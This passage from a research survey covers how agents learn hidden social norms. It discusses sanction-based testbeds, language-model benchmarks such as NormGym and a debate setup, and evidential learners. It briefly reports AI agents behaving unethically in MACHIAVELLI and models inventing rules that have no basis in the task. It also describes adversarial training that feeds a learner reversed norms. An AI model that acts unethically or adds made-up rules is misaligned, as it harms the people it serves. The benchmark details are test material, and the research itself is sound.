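Enforcement can also remove the evidence that the classifier learns from. Once agents stop doing something because others punish it, the classifier sees no new examples and may forget that the act is forbidden. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning throughout training, rewards rose early and then fell, so they froze it after 50 million steps. They could not establish why rewards fell, but they suggest forgetting as one possible explanation. A long-running testbed could avoid the problem by occasionally adding newcomers who have not yet learned the norm.

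Because the norms emerge during training, there is no hidden norm to check the classifier against. A designer could add one by replacing some learning agents with scripted ones that zap anyone who plants blue. The script would also set how often these agents punish violations and how often they zap for other reasons.

### What to vary in a testbed with sanctions

The detection rate and the rate of mistaken sanctions determine how strongly a sanction, or the absence of one, counts as evidence about a norm. The table uses the formula of Cranefield and colleagues, with their settings in the top row and the rates from the carpet example in the third.

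| Violations noticed and punished | Stray sanctions per step | Factor for a sanction | Factor for silence | Silences that cancel one sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 98 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 58% | 1% | 58 | 0.42 | 4.7 |
| 58% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 | 2.9 |
| 58% | 20% | 3.3 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

The designer should also test learners that assume the wrong sanction rates. A learner that assumes sanction probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 has a break-even point of about 26%. If it uses reactions alone, in the long run it will classify acts sanctioned more often than this as forbidden and the rest as permitted. If competition for berries led to zaps on 30% of approaches, it would classify approaching berries as forbidden. With the settings of Cranefield and colleagues, the break-even point is about 46%, so the learner would miss a norm that the community enforces a third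 of the time.

The same person can also issue several stray sanctions. If one bystander dislikes seeing people on the carpet and scolds three of them, the formula multiplies three factors of 12 and gets 1,728. The bystander's dislike could explain all three scoldings, so the true factor is much smaller. A testbed should have several sanctioners, some with personal dislikes, and record who punished whom.

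*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes enforcement by a central authority, by other agents and by the agent itself. Self-enforcement, such as guilt, may leave nothing for an observer to see. A community can also make violations impossible instead of punishing them. A locked gate in front of the carpet would produce the same detours as a norm, without any violations or sanctions, so a learner needs to know which moves the environment allows.

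Cranefield and colleagues assume that a sanction immediately follows the step that caused it, and note that allowing for delays would require a more complex formula. If the observer knows only that some step in a run caused a sanction, the factor falls from 12 to 3.5 in a run of four steps and to 1.3 in a run of 20. Delays of known length reduce the factor less, because the learner can count back to the step that caused the sanction.

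Testbeds can differ in whether a sanction names its cause. Suppose someone scolds a demonstrator for stepping on a cell that is both red and carpeted. "Never red" and "never carpet" each gain a factor of 12. If another demonstrator then steps on a bare red cell without a reaction, the factor for "never red" drops to 5, and it takes several more such steps to rule it out. A sanctioner who mentions the carpet resolves the ambiguity at once, but only for learners that can use the remark. The designer can give all learners the same information by attaching the proposition "carpet" to the recorded sanction.

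## Communities with hidden norms for language-model agents

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave before they are tested. If the hidden norm were that people return their trays after a meal, as in Tan and Ong's study of human observers, a model could comply without observing anyone, and its score would reflect its training rather than what it had inferred in the testbed.

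Testbeds for language models often use arbitrary norms, also called "silly rules". A community might forbid leaving through the left door, or require every message to begin with the invented word "gramblix". A model can't learn which door or word from its training text, so an agent that complies reliably has probably learned the norm from the community. Prior knowledge can still have some influence, because a model may be predisposed to some arbitrary norms over others. Once a list of norms is online, later models may also be trained on it.

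### Text games with familiar norms

Annotated text games test whether an agent acts on norms it could have known beforehand. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labeling every morally relevant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

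An agent could not learn these norms from the games' own scores. On the routes human experts took, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Hendrycks and colleagues used their annotations only for evaluation and relied on RoBERTa, a language model trained on judgments about everyday situations, to identify immoral actions for the agent. Whenever RoBERTa rated an action as clearly immoral, their program subtracted 10 from the agent's value for that action, which in effect banned it. The average immorality score per episode fell from 3.13 to 1.90, while the agent still completed just under 4% of each game.

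Using the annotations directly to ban actions reduced the score to 0.13. An agent that knew the norms could therefore comply almost perfectly, and most of the remaining 1.90 came from RoBERTa's mistakes. But nothing that happened in a game could correct those mistakes, so the result measures knowledge of norms rather than learning.

Two later suites also use familiar norms. In MACHIAVELLI, an agent pursues goals in text stories by choosing actions from a menu. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained with reinforcement learning and no ethical guardrails achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often. *TextQuests* (2025) uses the Jiminy Cricket annotation scheme with newer language models. It recommends dividing total harm by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. An agent that gets stuck early has little opportunity to do harm. The human experts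 in the 2021 study completed every game and scored 14.12 for immorality, more than four times the unrestricted agent's score.

### NormGym: a newcomer among rule-followers

NormGym places a newcomer in a gridworld community of six to ten agents, with planners controlling everyone else. Its ten layouts include a café, a library and a post office. The newcomer must reach two goals in order, such as the counter and then a particular door. An agent that breaks the hidden norm carries a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step. Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families.

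| Family | Norms | What the norm depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when the agent moves | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Where others are standing | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Who is using a shared resource | Only one agent at a time may occupy the marked zone |

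An agent earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each violation. A test episode lasts at most 100 steps, so even the longest detour takes away fewer points than one violation. A newcomer that has learned the norm therefore has no reason to break it to save time, unlike the agent with a mild carpet penalty in the earlier example.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At every step, the model receives an image and a text description of the scene, then returns an action, its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. Li and colleagues freeze the last belief and copy it into the prompt for six test episodes, three in the café with new starts and goals and three in a layout the newcomer has not seen. There are 300 test episodes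 across all 50 norms.

An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating any norm, so a newcomer that stands still scores zero. The table gives the percentage of café episodes that were joint successes.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
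| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Deep reinforcement learner | 44.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| Best human on each norm (25 norms) | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |
| Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Norm oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Norm-blind planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0 and 3.3%. In the unseen layouts, Opus and Sol scored only a few points lower than in the café.

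The bottom three rows are reference points for the others. The norm-blind planner reached all its goals but broke the norm every time, as the design of the test episodes guarantees. The oracle's perfect score shows that every episode has a solution. Telling Sol the norm raised its joint success by 47 points, and the remaining gap of only nine points reflects failures to apply a norm it knew. It also raised Sol's rate of reaching goals from 86.3% to 99.7%, so not knowing the norm had interfered with the task too. There is no equivalent run for Opus, so its failures cannot be divided this way.

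Opus's lead over Sol depends on the mix of norms. All 16 coordination norms concern the shape of a queue. Opus succeeded in 32 of the 48 episodes testing these norms, and Sol in 10. Across the other three families, Sol succeeded in 56 of 102 episodes and Opus in 51. The three café episodes for each norm rely on the same learned belief, so they are not independent tests. If they always succeeded or failed together, the standard error of each overall score would be about seven points.

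### Baselines on unequal terms

The deep reinforcement learner is a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm. Each network took a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as a language model. The table shows results for the better of two network designs.

The network mostly learned that moving was dangerous, without learning which moves were safe, so its low score does not mean that a million steps contain too little evidence about a norm. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the same design reached 98.3% of its goals. With the penalties, it reached 16%, spent 55% of its steps waiting, and did nothing but wait in a fifth of the test episodes. Adding points for each step towards a goal raised the share of goals reached from 16% to 54.7%, but joint success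 fell to 7.3%.

The human figure, by contrast, may overstate how well a typical participant did. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a random set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm, and the table includes only the best result for each norm. The overall score of 88% corresponds to success on 22 of the 25 norms. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88% of the time. A typical participant may therefore have done worse than Opus, which had one attempt at learning each norm. The human result does support the main point Li and colleagues use it to make, that people can solve the tasks.

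### Learning mostly from one's own violations

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and being penalized. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply.

In one run, Sol decided that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and gave it up only when it received a penalty itself. NormGym punishes every violation, so a single unpunished move refutes the rule. Even if Sol had assumed that the community punished only one violation in ten, 173 unpunished moves would have reduced the odds that its rule was correct by a factor of about 80 million.

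The testbed's record of past events may contribute to this. Each prompt includes the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps when the newcomer was penalized. According to the prompt templates, the record lists everyone's positions but only the newcomer's own penalties. Another agent's red cross appears in the image for one step, and after that the model can recall it only if it wrote about it in its reasoning or its belief. Human participants could use their own memories and mostly reported learning from others or from both sources equally. The experiment would be a fairer test of learning from others if the record kept everyone's penalties in the same form.

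### Fine-tuning on some norms and testing on others

To train the skill directly, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate version for each norm family, so a model tested on queue norms had been trained on other queue norms. The training tasks were picking the norm from a list, choosing a compliant action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

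| Training task | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a compliant action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge another agent's move | 0% | 23.5% |
| Choose and judge | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result was seven successes in 51 episodes (13.7%), from one training run per family. The models did learn the exercises. On unseen norms, their accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9% at judging moves and from 16.6% to 47.0% at picking the norm. But their beliefs still barely changed after they watched other agents.

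The training prompts contained the episode's history up to that point, including observed sanctions. If the full test used the same ten-step record as the main experiment, the models were trained with evidence that was missing from the test. This could explain some of the gap between the exercises and the test.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In a café, a sanction marks an agent at the moment it does something wrong. In conversation, people often express disapproval by withdrawing, which reveals much less about the cause. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, built a testbed around this kind of sanction. A newcomer and two established agents discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. For each question:

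1. All three agents write an answer with their reasoning.
2. A program checks whether the newcomer's message satisfies the hidden norm.
3. If it does, the newcomer receives the other agents' reasoning. If not, they reply only "No response."
4. The newcomer revises its answer, and the exchange repeats for three rounds.

The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the other two are copies of GPT-5 nano. Reading the other two models' reasoning makes the newcomer's answers more accurate, so learning the norm has a practical benefit. In many early rounds the newcomer only observes the discussion, and it does this less and less as the debates go on.

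The 48 norms govern the text of a message. Thirty-eight are instructions that a program can easily check, such as including a dagger symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with a farewell. The other ten involve invented words, such as writing "drendal" instead of "and". Some of the 48 are easier to satisfy by accident than the norms in NormGym. A message might contain the word "consider" or have three paragraphs anyway, so each norm needs its own norm-blind success rate for comparison.

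Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a "normative module", a separate model that edits its messages before they go out. They compared four designs.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the message to match the established agents' transcripts, without stating a rule |
| Infer and edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Theory of mind | Estimates what each established agent believes about the norm, forms its own hypothesis, then edits |
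| Contrastive | Compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that drew a refusal, then edits |

The direct edit design did best, satisfying the norm 61% of the time on average. The model behind the module mattered as much as the design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across designs, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. The infer and edit design was especially sensitive to the model, satisfying the norm 63% of the time with Gemma but only 6% with Qwen, probably because an error in the description carries over into every edit.

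More elaborate reasoning about other agents did not help much. In a separate test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, the theory-of-mind module satisfied the norm 20.0% of the time. Asking it to estimate what the other agents thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1% but required 40% more model calls per update.

Norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase were the easiest, with a 61% success rate, compared with 30% for replacing one word with another and 17% for using a word an exact number of times. Success also varied within these categories. With Qwen3 8B, direct edit followed the norm of beginning messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" as the word only 1.6% of the time. A testbed should therefore include several versions of each norm and repeat each run, or chance differences may look like differences between methods.

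A contradictory instruction may also have lowered the contrastive module's scores. Its editing prompt requires plain text with no special characters, yet 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. Wynn and colleagues report that the module never satisfied the norm in many of the combinations they tested, including the star emoji norm with Qwen3 8B.

### Does memory need a module?

Wynn and colleagues also tested a newcomer without a module. It could read records of its last ten debates but rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They conclude that language models need an explicit component for learning norms.

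The comparison does not isolate that component, because the instructions differ too. The memory-only newcomer's prompt does not mention a norm. It tells the agent to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others avoid discussion, which might lead it to apologise or ask questions instead of looking for a pattern. Three of the modules are told in their prompts that a hidden rule exists, and direct edit is told to match how the others communicate.

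NormGym also gives reason to doubt the conclusion. Its language models have a short record of events, an instruction to infer the norm and a space to write down their current belief, but no separate module. Opus succeeded in more than half of the episodes with this setup. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it would help to run a simple control in which the memory-only newcomer gets one added sentence explaining that the group has a hidden convention.

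### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer that copies everything it sees can appear to have learned a norm. To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual established agents habits that did not affect whether they would share their reasoning. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, and the habits were to include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". A theory-of-mind module inferred that every response must contain all four.

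The newcomers copied such habits widely. Module-model combinations that followed the norm more often also tended to copy the habits more often, and many copied them more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which focus more on sanctions, copied somewhat less. The measure counts a message if it contains any of the habits, which makes the rates look high. For example, a newcomer that copied each of three habits independently in 30% of messages would have a copying rate of 66%.

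Copying everything was also a sensible strategy in this test. A message with the lightning bolt and all three habits gets the same access as a message with the bolt alone, and the extra words take almost no effort to add. But a newcomer that always includes all four features never learns which one matters. If it knew that exactly one was required, it could find out with two messages. The first would include two of the features, and the reply would show which pair contained the required one. The second would include one feature from that pair.

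Wynn and colleagues therefore ran another test in which copying had a downside. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these habits would have little room left for its answer. Preschool children copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a downside, but the models did not seem to become more selective. Answer accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for almost every combination, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half.

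Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models imitate without distinguishing enforced behaviour from noise. That is plausible, particularly because the modules that had copied the most also lost the most. But the long habits could also have hurt performance because a lightning bolt is harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets. Repeating the test with the same habits but no word limit would separate the two explanations.

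### Why the two distractor tests disagree

Li and colleagues also planted an irrelevant habit, and the result was much more favourable. They chose eight norms on which Sol had succeeded in every test episode and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The agents all left through the same door if the norm concerned procedure, and paused after every move if it concerned access or allocation. Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm.

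The habit did interfere with the other two norms, both of which forbade a particular door. In one case, Sol took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way and missed the rule about the door. "Never named the habit" therefore understates the habit's effect, but the effect was still much smaller than the widespread copying in the debates.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of norms. Sol had already mastered all eight without the habit, so the test shows only whether a distraction can disrupt its performance on norms it finds easy. Sol might be more likely to accept a regular habit as an explanation when it only half understands a norm. The debate test was not limited to norms the newcomer had mastered.

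The tests also measure different things. The debate test counts copied habits directly, whereas copying lowers joint success in NormGym only if it leads to a violation or an unreached goal. A newcomer that paused after every move could still succeed if it finished within 100 steps. For the procedure norms, the task specified which door to use, so a newcomer that copied the others' choice of door would usually have failed the task. Sol might have copied some pauses without affecting its score, and it had a strong reason not to copy the others' choice of door.

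Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debates, but this may not be the main reason for the difference. Within the debates, better norm-followers copied more. NormGym's strongest models also added rules even when no habit had been planted. Sol classified the rules in the models' final beliefs and labelled 43% of those from Opus as having no basis in the norm or the task.

The feedback probably matters more. Each time Sol moved without pausing and received no red cross, it had direct evidence that pausing was optional. A debate newcomer gets equally clear evidence only if it happens to follow the norm while leaving out a habit. Otherwise, any missing feature could explain "No response."

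The modules' instructions also make copying more likely. Direct edit has to match the patterns in the transcripts, which include the habits. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules look for differences between the established agents' messages and the newcomer's, which at first lack both the norm and the habits. The theory-of-mind module also receives the established agents' messages without speaker labels, which makes it harder to notice when only one of them has a given habit.

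Designers could change these differences one at a time to find out which matter. In NormGym, they could record how often the newcomer pauses with and without the habit, and include norms that it has only partly learned. In the debates, they could run each module with Sol, add speaker labels, and have the established agents name the missing feature when they refuse to share their reasoning.

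## Surveys and testimony as data for evidential learners

An evidential learner can directly use testimony, such as a community member telling a newcomer which feature its messages lack. Tests of the main Dempster-Shafer norm learners used survey answers and statements about rules, but no recorded behavior such as a detour around a carpet. IRL, in contrast, does not use survey answers. This mismatch is the main obstacle to comparing the two families, because no published score for one shows how well the other performs.

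### What people call permitted

The 2017 learner of Sarathy and colleagues used data from two online experiments. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of them. In one experiment, 100 people looked at photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path, and had 60 seconds per picture to type actions that one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Each person named only one of these three kinds of action throughout. The answers depended heavily on the scene. Of the seven permitted actions people named most often for each of the eight scenes, 84% came up for only one scene.

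In the other experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions per picture. Seven were the most frequent answers for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. People asked about permission accepted the scene's own actions in 97% of judgments and the actions from other scenes in 66%. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%.

People also left out many actions that they would accept. Only 32% typed "using computers" when listing what is permitted in a library, but 95% said it was permitted when asked directly. A learner that treated unlisted actions as not permitted would have got this norm wrong.

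Sarathy and colleagues trained their learner only on the permission answers. They found less agreement about prohibitions and left them for a separate study, although most hidden norms in the testbeds described so far are prohibitions.

### How the 2017 learner updates its intervals

The learner takes a context, a list of actions and the participants' answers, and works as follows:

1. It starts with all the mass on the full set of possible yes-and-no combinations, so every norm has the interval [0, 1].
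2. It reads one participant's answers, d.
3. For each norm N, it computes the belief in N given those answers, and a matching plausibility:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

4. It mixes the result with the old value, using weights p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1, and does the same for plausibility:

Bel_new(N) = p₁ · Bel_old(N) + p₂ · Bel(N | d)

5. It moves on to the next participant.

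Here N ∩ d is the set of possibilities that fit the answers and include the norm, and d \ N is the set of those that fit the answers but exclude it. If a participant answers every question, only one possibility fits, so the conditional belief and plausibility are both 1 after a yes and both 0 after a no. A yes moves both ends of the interval towards 1, a no moves both towards 0, and either answer multiplies the width by p₁.

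Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents that walk from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in, while Agent 2 is unsure near the door. Each survey participant's set of answers stands in for one observation of what people do. The table shows some of the final intervals for "this is permitted".

| Action | Participants who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
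|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

Agent 1 distinguished the two contexts and correctly returned [0, 1] for the two norms on which it had no data. Its other ten intervals are all 0.36 to 0.38 wide, whether people were unanimous or split. The width depends only on the number of answers, while disagreement shifts the interval's position. Sarathy and colleagues, however, write that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among participants.

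All ten intervals contain the share of participants who said yes, but the update method almost guarantees this. If that share is x and the remaining width is w, the update produces an interval close to [(1 − w)x, (1 − w)x + w], which contains x for any x between 0 and 1. The test confirms that the algorithm tracks a separate average for each context, but it could hardly have shown that the intervals were wrong.

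Agent 2 counted answers near the door towards both rooms, so its intervals for the four actions common to both rooms are only about 0.22 wide. But of its ten intervals that can be compared with survey data, six exclude the survey share, two of them by just 0.01. An evaluator who took narrow intervals as a sign of good evidence would rank Agent 2 above Agent 1.

A later robot used even narrower intervals. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a Pepper robot asks people whether an action is acceptable in a scene, and sets each new norm's interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1] after a single answer. If it then used the update above, the width would stay at zero and would not reflect how many answers the robot had collected.

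### Dempster's rule

The 2017 update is a running average. The standard way to merge evidence in this theory is Dempster's rule of combination. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and puts the product on whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common. Their products add up to the conflict, K, which the rule discards before scaling the rest back up to a total of 1:

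m(C) = [Σ m₁(A) · m₂(B) over all A and B with A ∩ B = C] / (1 − K)

Suppose that six people comment on the carpet. Five each put mass 0.5 on "forbidden", one puts 0.5 on "permitted" (meaning not forbidden), and each leaves the other 0.5 uncommitted. The first five agree, so there is no conflict yet. Each new source halves the uncommitted mass, which leaves 1/32 uncommitted and 31/32 on "forbidden". Adding the sixth source gives four products:

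| | Sixth source: "permitted", 1/2 | Sixth source: uncommitted, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First five: "forbidden", 31/32** | Conflict, 31/64 | "Forbidden", 31/64 |
| **First five: uncommitted, 1/32** | "Permitted", 1/64 | Uncommitted, 1/64 |

The rule discards the conflicting mass of 31/64 and divides each remaining mass by their total, 33/64. Belief in "forbidden" is 31/33 = 0.939. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in "permitted", or 32/33 = 0.970.

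### The discarded conflict

The rule discarded 48% of the mass in this example, yet the final interval is only 0.03 wide and doesn't show that the sources conflicted. In the 1980s, Ronald Yager proposed adding the conflicting mass to the uncommitted mass instead. With the same six sources, that would give the interval [0.484, 0.984].

Lotfi Zadeh's objection uses a more extreme case. In a version about norms, one witness assigns 0.99 to "obligatory" and 0.01 to "optional" (neither required nor forbidden), while another assigns 0.99 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional". The two agree only on "optional", so the rule discards 99.99% of the mass and assigns a mass of 1 to "optional", even though both witnesses thought it almost impossible.

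Discarding conflict is defensible if a mass of 0.5 means a 50% chance that the speaker is reliable. The conflict is then the probability that two people who contradict each other are both reliable. Their disagreement rules that case out, so it should be discarded. On this reading, the mistake in Zadeh's example is that neither witness leaves any mass uncommitted.

The defence doesn't help if the sources are not independent. Five statements from one person, or from one person and four others repeating what that person said, should count as one source, as should repeated scoldings from one bystander. Combining a single 0.5 on "forbidden" with a single 0.5 on "permitted" gives [0.333, 0.667].

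### Learning norms from testimony

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus developed the other main evidential learner, which does use Dempster's rule. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), they record how common a behaviour is separately from whether people approve of it. Cheating, for example, is common, but few people would call it permissible. They distinguish three basic statuses: obligatory, optional and impermissible. Weaker claims are sets of these, so "permissible" is {obligatory, optional} and "omissible" is {optional, impermissible}.

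These sets let a learner record ambiguous evidence without guessing. In one of Olson and Forbus's examples, a child visiting a restaurant for the first time sees someone throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. The child can't tell whether throwing shells is required or merely allowed, so the mass goes on {obligatory, optional}. This case is only an illustration, and their learner works from explicit statements.

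Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), sets out the full theory. For each statement, the learner assigns a mass equal to the speaker's reliability to the status expressed and leaves the rest uncommitted. In one example, a visitor wants to know whether islanders think people must wear shoes in public. Karli, talking freely in a library, says that you don't have to, so the visitor assigns 0.9 to "omissible". Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor suspects that he is speaking under pressure and assigns only 0.3 to "obligatory". The conflict is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the combined interval for "omissible" is [0.863, 0.959]. Olson counts a norm as believed if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9, and the midpoint here is 0.911, so the visitor believes that shoes are not required.

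The reliability figures come from introspection, with hearers asking how often they would state their true beliefs in the speaker's position and assuming that the speaker is similar. Olson considers checking statements against what people do, but rejects this because people often act against norms they sincerely hold. He concedes that an artificial agent has no experience of its own to consult. In a testbed, the experimenter could avoid this problem by setting each speaker's honesty.

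Olson changes Dempster's rule in two ways. First, every source must leave some mass uncommitted, so no speaker can cancel out the others' testimony. If both of Zadeh's witnesses leave 10% uncommitted, the rule returns 0.47 each for "obligatory" and "forbidden" and only 0.01 for "optional". Second, the learner tracks which statements it has already merged, so processing the same statement again changes nothing. However, new statements from the same person still count as new evidence, and Olson notes that one speaker could flood the learner with them.

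He proves that the theory never accepts two incompatible statuses for the same behaviour, and that accepting "obligatory" also means accepting "permissible". This guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since a learner that accepted no norms would be just as consistent. The running time grows linearly with the number of statements.

The test used 109 distinct situations from questionnaires in moral psychology, 34 about moral norms and 75 about conventions. Olson encoded the norm behind each one as a statement in logic, gave the statements to the learner and then asked it about the same situations. All 109 answers were correct, but the settings guaranteed that result. With reliability at 0.9, a single statement produces the interval [0.9, 1], whose midpoint of 0.95 is above the threshold. Any reliability of at least 0.8 would have given a perfect score. The test shows that the program works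 as designed, but it doesn't show whether the program can infer a norm from mixed evidence.

In a second condition, Olson reversed every statement, so that hitting people became obligatory. Without safeguards, the learner adopted all the reversed norms. With seven built-in moral axioms, such as a ban on harming others, it resisted 28 of the 34 reversed moral norms but adopted 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) reported an earlier version of this test. Such axioms are useful in a deployed system, but in a testbed they would lower a learner's score whenever the hidden norm conflicts with them.

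Neither group has since used recorded behaviour to fill this gap. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) turned to planning under norms that change over time, and Olson's dissertation leaves learning by watching other agents to future work. Malle has also worked on reward learning. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, an algorithm learns the norms of a context as a reward function from people's instructions to a simulated robot and their feedback on its actions.

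### Turning trajectories into masses

An evidential learner needs a rule, here called an adapter, that turns each recorded demonstration into a mass function. *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) contains a small hand-written example. A flower seller approaches a tourist on Rome's Spanish Steps, and the model tracks the tourist's belief that the flower is a gift. Offering the flower as a gift and forcing it on the tourist each put 0.3 on "gift", although by the paper's own account forcing it could be evidence for the opposite. Each second of waiting adds another 0.05.

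Even the length of a time step affects the resulting belief in such a scheme. At one observation per second, ten seconds of waiting gives a belief of 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. If the scene were recorded ten times a second without rescaling the mass, the same wait would give 0.99.

An adapter for the carpet room must also specify which status a detour supports, how much mass the detour gets, and which runs count as independent. The table shows how different choices change the results for the same five detours and one unpunished crossing. In every row, the crossing has a mass of 0.5, and each piece of evidence leaves its remaining mass uncommitted. The crossing supports "permitted", except in the third row, where it supports {obligatory, optional}, as in the peanut-shell example.

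| What the adapter assumes about a detour | Belief in "forbidden" | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| It puts 0.5 on "forbidden" | 0.939 | 0.970 |
| The same, but one person made all five detours, which count once | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| It shows only that crossing isn't obligatory: 0.5 on {optional, forbidden} | 0 | 0.500 |
| Its mass depends on route length; the detour is two steps longer | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
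| Its mass depends on route length; the detour is two steps shorter | 0.307 | 0.654 |

With Olson's threshold, the learner would accept the prohibition in the first and fourth rows and reject it in the others. In the third row, belief in "forbidden" would stay at zero however many detours the learner observed, because avoiding something is compatible with its being optional. This is the most cautious reading of the behaviour, and under it the learner cannot find any prohibition without sanctions or testimony.

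The last two rows use the earlier calculation of a detour's evidential weight. If a share s of norm-blind agents would take the same route, the adapter puts a mass of 1 − s on "forbidden". This mass is 0.88 when the detour is two steps longer and 0.12 when it is two steps shorter. With only two possibilities, Dempster's rule multiplies the ratio of their plausibilities by 1/s for every detour, the same factor a Bayesian learner would use. The fixed mass of 0.5 ignores route length, so it would return [0.939, 0.970] in both rooms.

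The more accurate adapter needs a planner, the task reward and a model of how demonstrators choose routes. A learner of constraints from behaviour uses much the same information, so the two methods would have fairly similar inputs. But a good score would then be due more to the adapter than to the evidential learner. If the adapter instead assigns a fixed mass of 0.5, a poor score might only show that 0.5 was a bad choice. The designer should therefore run several adapters and report each one as part of the method, because the choice of adapter could determine whether the evidential learner beats IRL.

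Another option is to show people the recorded runs and ask them what is permitted in the room, as Sarathy and colleagues did with photographs. The evidential learner would receive the answers and the reward learner would receive the runs. Each would have the data it was built for, but the people watching would already have inferred the norms from the behaviour, a step the reward learner has to do itself.

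## Varying the number and reliability of demonstrations

In the adapter examples above, one crossing of the carpet always carried a mass of 0.5, whatever its cause. But a slip, a deliberate violation and a permitted exception call for different conclusions, so a designer who wants to test a learner on poor evidence should first decide what is wrong with the evidence.

| Condition | How to create it | What the recordings show | What a good learner concludes |
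|---|---|---|---|
| Few demonstrations | Keep only some of the compliant runs | No crossings, but many missing starts and goals | The norm, held less firmly |
| Clumsy demonstrators | Replace some chosen actions with random ones | Crossings about as common on short detours as on long ones | The norm, and a rate of slips |
| Deliberate violators | Mix in runs from a norm-blind agent | Crossings wherever they save steps | The norm, and the share of runs that ignore it |
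| Legitimate exceptions | Plant a norm such as "never carpet unless the alarm is ringing" | Crossings only while the alarm is ringing | The norm with its exception |

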